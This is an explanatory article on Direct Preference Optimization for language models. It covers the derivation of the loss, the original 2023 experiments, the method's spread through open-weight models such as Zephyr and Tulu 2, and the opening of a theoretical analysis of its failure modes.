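# Direct Preference Optimization: its rapid adoption in open-weight models and the failure modes found afterwards

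## What DPO does and what its authors claimed in 2023

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Training shifts the model towards answers like the better one. Six researchers at Stanford University published the method in May 2023. Until then, the usual way to learn from such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score higher. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model with one loss function on a fixed dataset.

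Makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) quickly adopted DPO, starting with Zephyr in October 2023. Papers published in 2024 reported that DPO can make answers longer without making them better, that more training can make a model worse, and that the probability of the preferred answers can fall while the loss improves. These problems are much easier to follow if you know the loss function, which is short.

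### Preference training before DPO

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, from a vast body of text. That training alone does not make it answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling.

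The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. But SFT doesn't show the model what to avoid, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. Developers therefore use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l (w and l stand for winner and loser).

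RLHF turns these pairs into a score. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which every answer has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and the DPO derivation depends on this. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training fits it to the pairs by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

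Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy and the symbol π, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a check the policy would wander into strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little, since the reward model learned from answers of roughly the SFT model's kind. So the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model π_ref:

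$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The setting β controls how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

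Most groups optimised this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). A full run therefore has four networks to manage (policy, reference, reward model and critic), and it must keep generating text during training. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed with slight changes, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

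### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective and work out its solution on paper. Writing out the KL term and dividing through by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward can then move inside the logarithm as exp(r/β), where it multiplies the reference model's probability. That product does not sum to one over all answers, so it needs a normaliser:

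$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

After this step the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and the normalised distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only where the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

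The formula scales the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², about 7.4.

Earlier work already had this formula. It is hard to use directly, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer to the prompt and nobody can add those up. The new move was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

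$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone and so has the same value for both answers in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two language models and nothing else. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and fitting to the data, exactly as one would fit a reward model, yields the DPO loss:

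$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here ρ_w and ρ_l are the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred answers, log(π_θ/π_ref). Multiplying an answer's log-ratio by β gives its implicit reward, a score that rises as the policy makes the answer more probable relative to the reference model. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this score. In practice, the program computes the log-probabilities of two answers under two models, subtracts, and applies σ. The code for this in the paper's appendix is only a few lines long.

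The authors prove that the change of variables loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, any reward function can be converted to the log-ratio form by subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt. This changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

Their abstract goes further and describes DPO as solving the RLHF problem exactly. This claim needs qualification because the derivation concerns the optimum for a policy that can take any form. A real dataset is finite and contains perhaps two answers per prompt, so many policies can fit those pairs equally well while treating other answers differently. PPO uses its reward model to score what the policy is currently writing (on-policy data), whereas basic DPO learns from answers collected beforehand, often from other models (off-policy data), without checking what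 the policy would write now.

### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the loss tells the optimiser how to change the model's parameters θ. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

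The second bracket pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the dispreferred answer down. The σ factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and one half when the policy has not yet moved from the reference model. It is near 0 when the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so pairs the model has already learned contribute little.

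Rafailov and colleagues thought this weight was essential. For comparison, they trained models with a plain "unlikelihood" loss, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, but without the weight. Given a Reddit post to summarise, the resulting model printed the word "when" over and over, so they left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

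Consider a single preference pair with β = 0.1. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it is a sizeable negative number. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer −40 and the dispreferred one −38, so that before training it slightly favors the dispreferred answer. The table shows this starting point and two policies that training might reach.

| | Preferred: log-prob. | Preferred: log-ratio | Dispreferred: log-prob. | Dispreferred: log-ratio | Gap | Loss |
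|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (policy = reference) | −40 | 0 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −37 | +3 | −43 | −5 | 8 | 0.371 |
| Policy B | −45 | −5 | −51 | −13 | 8 | 0.371 |

For policy A, the log-ratios are −37 − (−40) = 3 and −43 − (−38) = −5. The gap between them is 8, β times the gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and −log 0.69 is 0.371. The weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.31. The preferred answer has become about 20 times more probable and the other about 150 times less probable, which is the desired outcome.

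Policy B has exactly the same loss, but it makes the preferred answer about 150 times less probable than before training and reduces the probability of the dispreferred answer by an even larger factor. The loss and the weight both depend only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so neither keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling. Lambert notes that both probabilities often do fall in practice, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

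With a smaller β, the model must move further from the reference model before the gradient becomes small. For the model to be 95% confident in a pair, β times the gap must reach about 2.9, which requires a gap of about 29 when β = 0.1 and about 6 when β = 0.5.

DPO belongs to a family of methods now called direct alignment algorithms. Lambert identifies SLiC-HF, which never caught on, as the first. SLiC-HF also trains for a margin between the two answers' log-probabilities, but its loss, as Liu and colleagues present it, has a second term that directly raises the probability of a good answer. RRHF, another method from the same months, has a similar term and also divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. DPO has no separate term for raising the probability of a good answer and does not divide by length.

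### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The cleanest test was sentiment control, in which GPT-2-large was given the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, the researchers sampled four continuations and ranked them with the classifier, which produced six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

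Because the true reward was available, the authors could plot each method's reward against the policy's drift in KL divergence. They made 22 training runs across the methods, with β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, and evaluated every 100 steps. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward model. PPO's shortfall therefore came from the optimisation rather than the learned reward, so the strength of the result depends on how well the authors had tuned their own PPO.

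The summarisation experiment was closer to real use. The prompts were Reddit posts, the preference labels came from an earlier OpenAI project, and training started from an SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one, and a model's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won. DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's was 57%, each at sampling temperature 0 (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). At high temperatures PPO's win rate fell as far as the base model's, while DPO's fell much less. The authors reported that they had barely tuned β, although they set it to 0.5 here and to 0.1 by default elsewhere.

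They then ran both models on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which were out of distribution (unlike the training examples). Both did worse against the human-written summaries, but DPO still led, winning 36% of comparisons to PPO's 26% at temperature 0.

To check GPT-4's judgments, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared summaries themselves. They preferred DPO's to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. That lead is modest given the margin of error of six to eight points either way, since the judgments cover only about 150 pairs of summaries, most of them judged twice. Two people looking at the same pair agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often.

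The same check showed that changing one sentence in GPT-4's instructions reversed the winner between DPO and PPO. When the instruction asked only which summary better covered the important points, DPO won 47% of comparisons. When it also asked for concision, DPO won 54%, which suggests that DPO's summaries were, if anything, more concise than PPO's on this task. The paper reasonably used the concise version for its main results, because it matched the volunteers' judgments better. Under the simpler instruction, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

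The third task was single-turn dialogue, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 170,000 conversations. No SFT model existed for this data, so the authors fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers to serve as the reference model. They used GPT-4 to compare DPO's answers with the human-preferred answers in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on those answers. It did about as well as, or better than, a more compute-intensive method that samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

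The dialogue experiment lacks a proper comparison with PPO. The paper reports that a publicly available PPO model did not beat the base Pythia model at any setting tried, which probably says more about that model than about PPO. It uses best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO instead. The claim that DPO matches or exceeds PPO therefore rests on the paper's experiments with film reviews and Reddit summaries.

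For dialogue, GPT-4 was instructed to judge which response was more helpful, with no mention of concision, and several of the sample answers in the appendix are long. Two of them, on the civil rights movement and on America's entry into the Second World War, stop only because they hit the length limit. Asked what 7 plus 2 is, the DPO model correctly answers nine, then explains at length an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The human-preferred answer in the dataset was 11, which GPT-4 judged correct. These few samples are weak evidence about length in general, but they show that long-winded answers were already visible in May 2023.

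### The questions the authors left open

In their closing paragraph on limitations, Rafailov and colleagues note that they had tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters and wanted to see it applied to models orders of magnitude larger. They warned that win rates computed by GPT-4 depend on the wording of the prompt. They also asked whether DPO could learn from unlabeled prompts, as PPO can, by having the model label them itself.

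They also asked how DPO generalises out of distribution, compared with learning from an explicit reward model. The news-article test was encouraging, but they called for more comprehensive study. In September 2024, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* partly answered the question by comparing how accurately the two kinds of reward tell preferred from dispreferred answers. DPO's implicit reward fitted the training data well enough but generalised less well than a separate reward model, especially where the test data differed from the training data. This result concerns how accurately DPO ranks answers, which is related to, but not the same as, the quality of the answers it writes.

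The authors' most pointed question was about overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the training objective keeps improving. In classical RLHF, this happens because the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear what form the problem would take, or whether it would occur at all. The authors asked how it would appear in DPO and whether one of their own figures might already show it.

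That figure shows the dialogue model's win rate during training. In the caption, they describe the improvement over the dataset's answers as fairly stable, and in the main text they cite the figure as evidence that DPO reaches its best performance quickly. They mention only in the limitations that the win rate then decreases slightly, and they ask whether this is overoptimization but ran no experiment to find out.

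The list omits two of the later findings. The authors knew that GPT-4 could favour long summaries, but they treated this as a fault in the judge and did not ask whether DPO training itself lengthens answers. They also described the gradient as increasing the probability of preferred answers, and did not question this.

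## Release records: how DPO became the usual choice for open models

In May 2023 most open-weight chat models had no preference training. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce the full pipeline, and that most models called aligned had only gone through SFT. One exception was StableVicuna, trained with PPO on public preference data in April 2023, which Lambert (2024) calls ahead of its time in *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford. DPO therefore rarely had to replace an established method, because for most makers of open models the alternative was to skip preference training.

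No model with a clear impact used DPO until the autumn, according to *Tülu 3*, a later post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

### Code in August, a breakthrough in October

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, maintains TRL, a library with ready-made programs for SFT, reward modelling and PPO. Version 0.5.0 added one for DPO, so a lack of code does not explain the wait. The release notes, TRL's *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, mistakenly call the method "Direct Policy Optimization". They credit the new trainer to a contributor called kashif, presumably Kashif Rasul, who later co-wrote the Zephyr paper.

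TRL's release notes for version 0.5.0 are undated, but every link in them leads to the library's old address, under the account lvwerra. In Hugging Face's (2023) log of documentation updates, the old address changes to the company's own between 8 and 9 August 2023. Version 0.5.0 therefore probably came out by 8 August, about ten weeks after the DPO paper.

Hugging Face also published a tutorial, *Fine-tune Llama 2 with DPO*, listed in a news index as PulseAugur's *Hugging Face introduces DPO for fine-tuning Llama 2 models*. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so the tutorial dates from then or later. In the library's early documentation, *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face told users to run SFT first so that the preference data would be in-distribution for the model. The example data came from the same Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues had used.

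So by late summer anyone with a set of preference pairs could run DPO without writing the loss. According to Lambert, they still needed the right data and settings, especially a surprisingly low learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. The successful models of that autumn used 5 × 10⁻⁷. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, from November 2023, Lambert gives the usual default in machine learning as 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times larger.

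This explanation is a little odd, because Rafailov and colleagues had used a default learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only twice the later value. Perhaps the people who tried DPO over the summer kept the learning rates they knew from other kinds of fine-tuning. The data may matter more than the learning rate. The papers on Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, the base model and preference dataset behind the first success, both date from October 2023, and Lambert also mentions in Interconnects a suspicion that something about UltraFeedback suits DPO. His account is a participant's recollection, since he co-wrote the Zephyr and Tulu 2 papers. Nobody seems to have tested the learning-rate explanation by running the summer's data with the autumn's settings.

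### Zephyr

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), a team at Hugging Face, set out in *Zephyr* to make a small chat model without human labels. They started from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, and trained it only on the output of other models.

The first stage was SFT on UltraChat, 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of it made capitalization errors and tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations.

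The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each answered by four different models from a pool that included Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 had rated every answer for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the dispreferred one. They did this instead of always picking the worst answer because they wanted more variety and pairs that were harder to tell apart. They sampled no answers from the model they were training, so the data were off-policy.

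DPO followed, with β at 0.1 and batches of 32 pairs, or about 2,000 updates per epoch (one pass through the data). The final model was trained for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors. For comparison, Interconnects estimates that a dataset good enough for a general reward model costs millions of dollars.

The result depended on two benchmarks, both with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, half of them follow-ups, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times the size of Zephyr and was trained by Meta using RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model had a win rate of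 92.7% and Zephyr 90.6%, a difference within two standard errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo (7.94) and GPT-4 (8.99) scored higher than Zephyr on MT-Bench, and Zephyr was much weaker than both in mathematics and coding.

DPO accounts for only part of the headline result, the win over a 70-billion-parameter model. Mistral's own chat version of the same base model, which the paper lists as an SFT model, had already scored 6.84, almost level with Llama 2 Chat 70B. The comparison with PPO is also uneven, because Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models of the time to use PPO, scored 6.19 but was built on Llama 2, a weaker base.

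An ablation in which the team left out or replaced one stage at a time is better evidence of what DPO added. Each stage in the ablation lasted one epoch.

| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

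DPO failed badly without SFT. The model could answer a question, but it never learned the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns. After SFT, DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 and the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.4 points. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain is smaller than the standard error on each win rate, which is about 1.2 points.

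The model in the third row was trained only to imitate the preferred answers used for DPO, and it got worse by 7 points on AlpacaEval. DPO's gains therefore depended on contrasting those answers with the worse ones.

### What the Zephyr team noticed

The released model reached 90.6%, compared with 86.1% in the ablation, after two further epochs of DPO. This gain is surprising because the model had already strongly overfitted after one epoch, when its implicit reward ranked the preferred answer higher in nearly all the training pairs. Further training could then lower the loss only by widening the gaps between answers the model already ranked correctly, and the loss does not ensure that a wider gap means better writing.

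Tunstall and colleagues were surprised to find that training past this point, where a developer would normally stop, did not lower MT-Bench or AlpacaEval scores. Their strongest model had three epochs of DPO. When SFT had lasted more than one epoch, however, longer DPO training made the model worse.

The Zephyr experiments probably do not establish that three epochs beat one, or that overfitting was harmless. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that MT-Bench differences as small as those between Zephyr's training schedules are often within the noise, and that research labs commonly just go with the highest score.

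The use of GPT-4 as the judge is a further difficulty, and "Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" names it as the main limitation. GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output, and long answers even when they may be wrong. GPT-4 had also rated the UltraFeedback answers that Zephyr trained on, which Interconnects describes as a kind of contamination that is hard to measure. A model that learned GPT-4's preferences, including any bad ones, would have scored well on both benchmarks.

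Tunstall and colleagues say they did not consider safety. In one of the samples in their appendix, both the SFT and DPO models wrote a scam text message when asked, and the DPO model added a note calling it fake and educational. A month later, other researchers ran Zephyr through ToxiGen, a test designed to elicit hateful remarks about particular groups. A classifier marked 64% of Zephyr's output as toxic, compared with zero for Llama 2 Chat. DPO shouldn't be blamed for this, though. Interconnects links the figure to the filtering of refusals from Zephyr's SFT data, and toxicity fell after DPO in the next model to use the recipe.

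None of this slowed Zephyr's adoption. The team released the model, data, code and tutorials together in a repository called the alignment handbook, so others could copy the recipe line by line. One group did so almost immediately.

### Tulu 2

The original DPO paper tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger scales as an open question. In November 2023, Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington reported results for larger models in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They fine-tuned the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 on a mixture of 326,154 examples, then applied Zephyr's DPO stage to each, training on UltraFeedback for three epochs at the same learning rate as Zephyr. The largest model took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips.

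Lambert and his colleagues had not expected one group's settings for a 7-billion-parameter model to work on one ten times the size. Lambert writes in Interconnects that it was the first time in his career that a first run had succeeded. Because the 70B result comes from one run, there are no others to show how the settings affected it.

Ivison and colleagues tested each model before and after DPO, so their design shows DPO's effect more clearly than Zephyr's comparison with other people's models. The table gives the before and after figures, with lengths in characters.

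| Size | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Answer length | TydiQA | Average of 7 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% → 85.1% | 6.30 → 6.27 | 1,248 → 1,437 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9% → 89.5% | 6.70 → 7.00 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70B | 86.6% → 95.1% | 7.49 → 7.89 | 1,011 → 1,414 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 8 to 11 points at every model size. It also raised the MT-Bench scores of the two larger models, but not that of the smallest. At the time, the 70B model had the best MT-Bench score of any open-weight model on the public leaderboard, and the second-best AlpacaEval score, just behind Xwin-LM 70B, which was trained with PPO.

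DPO lowered scores mainly on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages from a passage containing the answer. The 70B model lost 17.8 points there and ended up below the 7B model. Ivison and colleagues point out that both their SFT data and UltraFeedback are mostly English, so DPO probably pushed other languages further out of distribution. Longer answers may be a second cause, because TydiQA scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference answer, and a wordier reply loses marks even if it contains the right phrase. The paper's main results do not separate the two causes.

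The paper concludes that DPO improved open-ended writing without degrading the model's capabilities. This is roughly fair for English. At 70B, knowledge (MMLU) and coding rose by about half a point, while grade-school mathematics fell by 1.5 points and a set of hard reasoning tasks by 2.4. But the average over all seven tests fell by 1.7 points, even with AlpacaEval, the test of open-ended writing, included. The other six fell by 3.4 points on average, almost entirely because of TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test.

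DPO also made the answers longer, by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B. Ivison and colleagues therefore printed the lengths beside the win rates and stated that DPO training increases verbosity, in line with what others had found for RLHF. They thought their own models compared well on length. Zephyr's answers to the same questions averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice as many as those of Tulu 2's 7B model after DPO. According to Interconnects, the team could not explain the difference. Nobody published the length of Zephyr's answers before DPO, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to that training step.

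The AlpacaEval gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4 was the judge and the answers were longer. This is especially so for the 7B model, whose win rate rose by 11 points while its MT-Bench score did not change. An improvement in general quality should have raised both.

The Tulu 2 results also show how much these numbers depend on details of the test. Ivison and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, which AlpacaEval did not do by default, and measured a win rate of 86.3% for Zephyr, compared with 90.6% in Zephyr's own paper. They also noticed that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models trained on UltraFeedback had therefore seen some of the test questions, so the team left TruthfulQA out of comparisons involving those models.

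Interconnects reports per-epoch scores for the 70B model that resemble Zephyr's. AlpacaEval rose by about 5 points in the first epoch and 4 in the second. The third added very little, and Lambert writes that the team kept it "for mostly vibes reasons". In the same post, he tells people trying DPO at home that it is normal for the implicit rewards to go down during training, as they do when answers become less probable. He does not say whether this applies to the preferred answers as well as the dispreferred ones, and points readers to an explanation by one of DPO's authors on GitHub.

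### The releases that followed

After Tulu 2, companies as well as research groups released DPO models. Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, notes to a podcast with Lambert, lists Intel's Neural Chat and StableLM Zephyr, and calls DPO the "GPU poor" version of RLHF. The chip company Cerebras used DPO for BTLM-Chat and wrote in *Fine-tuning language models using direct preference optimization* that it matches the quality of RLHF with a simpler method. The original DPO paper made the same claim, but with qualifications that Cerebras left out.

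By January 2024, DPO was appearing in material for beginners. *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face*, a tutorial dated 23 January, shows how to train a Mistral model on a single GPU with TRL. Its title presents DPO as the way to do RLHF that year.

Two releases mattered more than the rest because of who made them: Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, which had an Instruct version for chat, and Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024. Phan, in *Post fine-tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, names both as users of DPO. Both companies could have afforded PPO, so cost alone does not explain their choice. Meta used PPO as well, in a recipe for Llama 3 that also included SFT, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several sampled answers) and DPO. TRL's documentation later promoted its DPO trainer by saying that the algorithm "was used to post-train Llama 3 and many other models".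 That is accurate, but it could easily lead readers to think that Llama 3 was trained without reinforcement learning.

Lambert adds Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia released in June 2024. In just over a year, the size of the largest model known to have used DPO had grown from 6 billion parameters to 340 billion.

DPO became the usual choice even though some models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher. Xwin-LM 70B, which used PPO, became the first model to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in September 2023, a month before Zephyr was released. Its developers published few details and no paper, so others had little to copy. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model that came after Tulu 2, used reinforcement learning with a new preference dataset and a reward model trained on rankings of several answers. It scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for Zephyr and 7.89 for the 70B Tulu 2. Lambert told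 the Stanford students in May 2024 that plenty of models still showed reinforcement learning ahead of DPO.

Lambert attributes DPO's popularity partly to practicality. The loss is simple to write and fits into the distributed training software that groups already have, so more people try it. But Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* also allows for luck: it "seems to have been up to chance" that the models that became prominent used DPO, helped by the arrival of UltraFeedback. That seems plausible, since people might have spent 2024 copying a PPO recipe if Xwin-LM had come with a handbook and Zephyr had not.

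### How common was DPO by mid-2024?

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that 9 of the top 10 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, used DPO somewhere in their training. This figure comes closest to measuring DPO's share. The Stanford group behind the paper includes three people who co-wrote the original DPO paper. They give the count in a single sentence, without naming the ten models, and date it only "at the time of this writing". The paper first appeared in March 2024 and was later revised, so the count could describe the ranking that spring or some months afterwards. It doesn't show when DPO became dominant.

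The count also includes only models that scored well on the leaderboard's tests. When Zephyr came out, these were four multiple-choice tests, which Tunstall and colleagues noted do not directly measure how well a model converses. One of the four was TruthfulQA, and UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA prompts, so a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback had an advantage in the ranking that was unrelated to the merits of DPO. Some of the nine may have reached the top ten partly because of this leak, in which case the count would overstate how common DPO was among models in general.

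Anyone could submit an entry, and many submissions were merges, which combine the parameters of existing models without further training. Others were light fine-tunes of somebody else's chat model. A merge of two DPO models has DPO in its history even if the person who made the merge never ran DPO. So nine entries might represent nine decisions to use DPO, or two or three decisions whose results the other models inherited.

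Undisclosed recipes cause the opposite error, because the count misses any model whose makers used DPO without saying so. Sources are unclear about how Mistral's first chat model was trained. Tunstall and colleagues list its training as SFT in one table and as not publicly available in another, while Latent Space calls Mistral-Instruct a DPO model without giving a version number. They may well be describing different versions.

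Even a statement that a model "used DPO" may not identify its loss function. A later TRL release, Hugging Face's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*, added three other loss functions to the same DPO trainer, so a developer could use any of them and still say they had used the DPO trainer. Most of this report's evidence concerns the original loss and may not apply to models trained with the others.

The claim that DPO was the default can be tested only if "default" is defined. DPO was the default in a given half-year if more than half of the groups that released an open-weight chat model, did their own preference training for it and published the method used DPO in its original form as a stage of that training. Counting groups this way leaves out merges and borrowed models. Requiring a published method also leaves out some groups, but it makes the omission explicit. Llama 3 counts as a use of DPO under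 this definition, but not as a case of DPO replacing reinforcement learning, a stronger claim that needs a separate count.

Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind. Of the open models described above that came out from September 2023 onwards, eight used DPO (Zephyr, Tulu 2, BTLM-Chat, Neural Chat, StableLM Zephyr, Mixtral Instruct, Llama 3 and Nemotron-4) and two used reinforcement learning without it (Xwin-LM and Starling). StableVicuna and Llama 2 Chat also used reinforcement learning without DPO, but they came out earlier. This tally may overstate DPO's share, because most of these names come from people who were writing about DPO and had reason to list its successes. The releases also span more than one half-year.

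Accounts from people in the field support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues describe DPO as widely adopted by the open-source community. Interconnects' 2024 *RLHF roundup* calls the DPO models of autumn 2023 the last major breakthrough in open alignment, and says that the situation has felt largely the same since. DPO therefore very probably met the definition in the first half of 2024. The case is weaker for the last months of 2023, because a handful of releases would be enough to change the conclusion.

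The claim applies only to open models. In November 2023, Interconnects reported that it had not heard of any company using DPO for a model sold through an API, and that it knew of at least one that had tried the method and decided against it.

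## Mathematical analysis: the warning of October 2023 and later theory

In October 2023, the month of Zephyr's release, researchers at Google DeepMind warned that DPO's protection against drift from the reference model can fail completely. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that when one answer always beats another in the data, the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, however heavily β penalises drift. The argument takes a few lines of algebra, and most preference datasets meet its main condition.

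### Deterministic preferences

Azar and colleagues first write RLHF and DPO as cases of one objective. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a judge prefers answer y to answer y′. The policy maximises the average of some increasing function Ψ of that probability, minus the usual KL penalty (they write τ for β):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

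The competing answers are drawn from the distribution μ. If Ψ is the log-odds function, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two rewards. The objective then has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, so a tiny gain on a nearly certain preference counts as much as a large gain on an evenly split one. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite difference in reward makes the Bradley–Terry formula give exactly 1.

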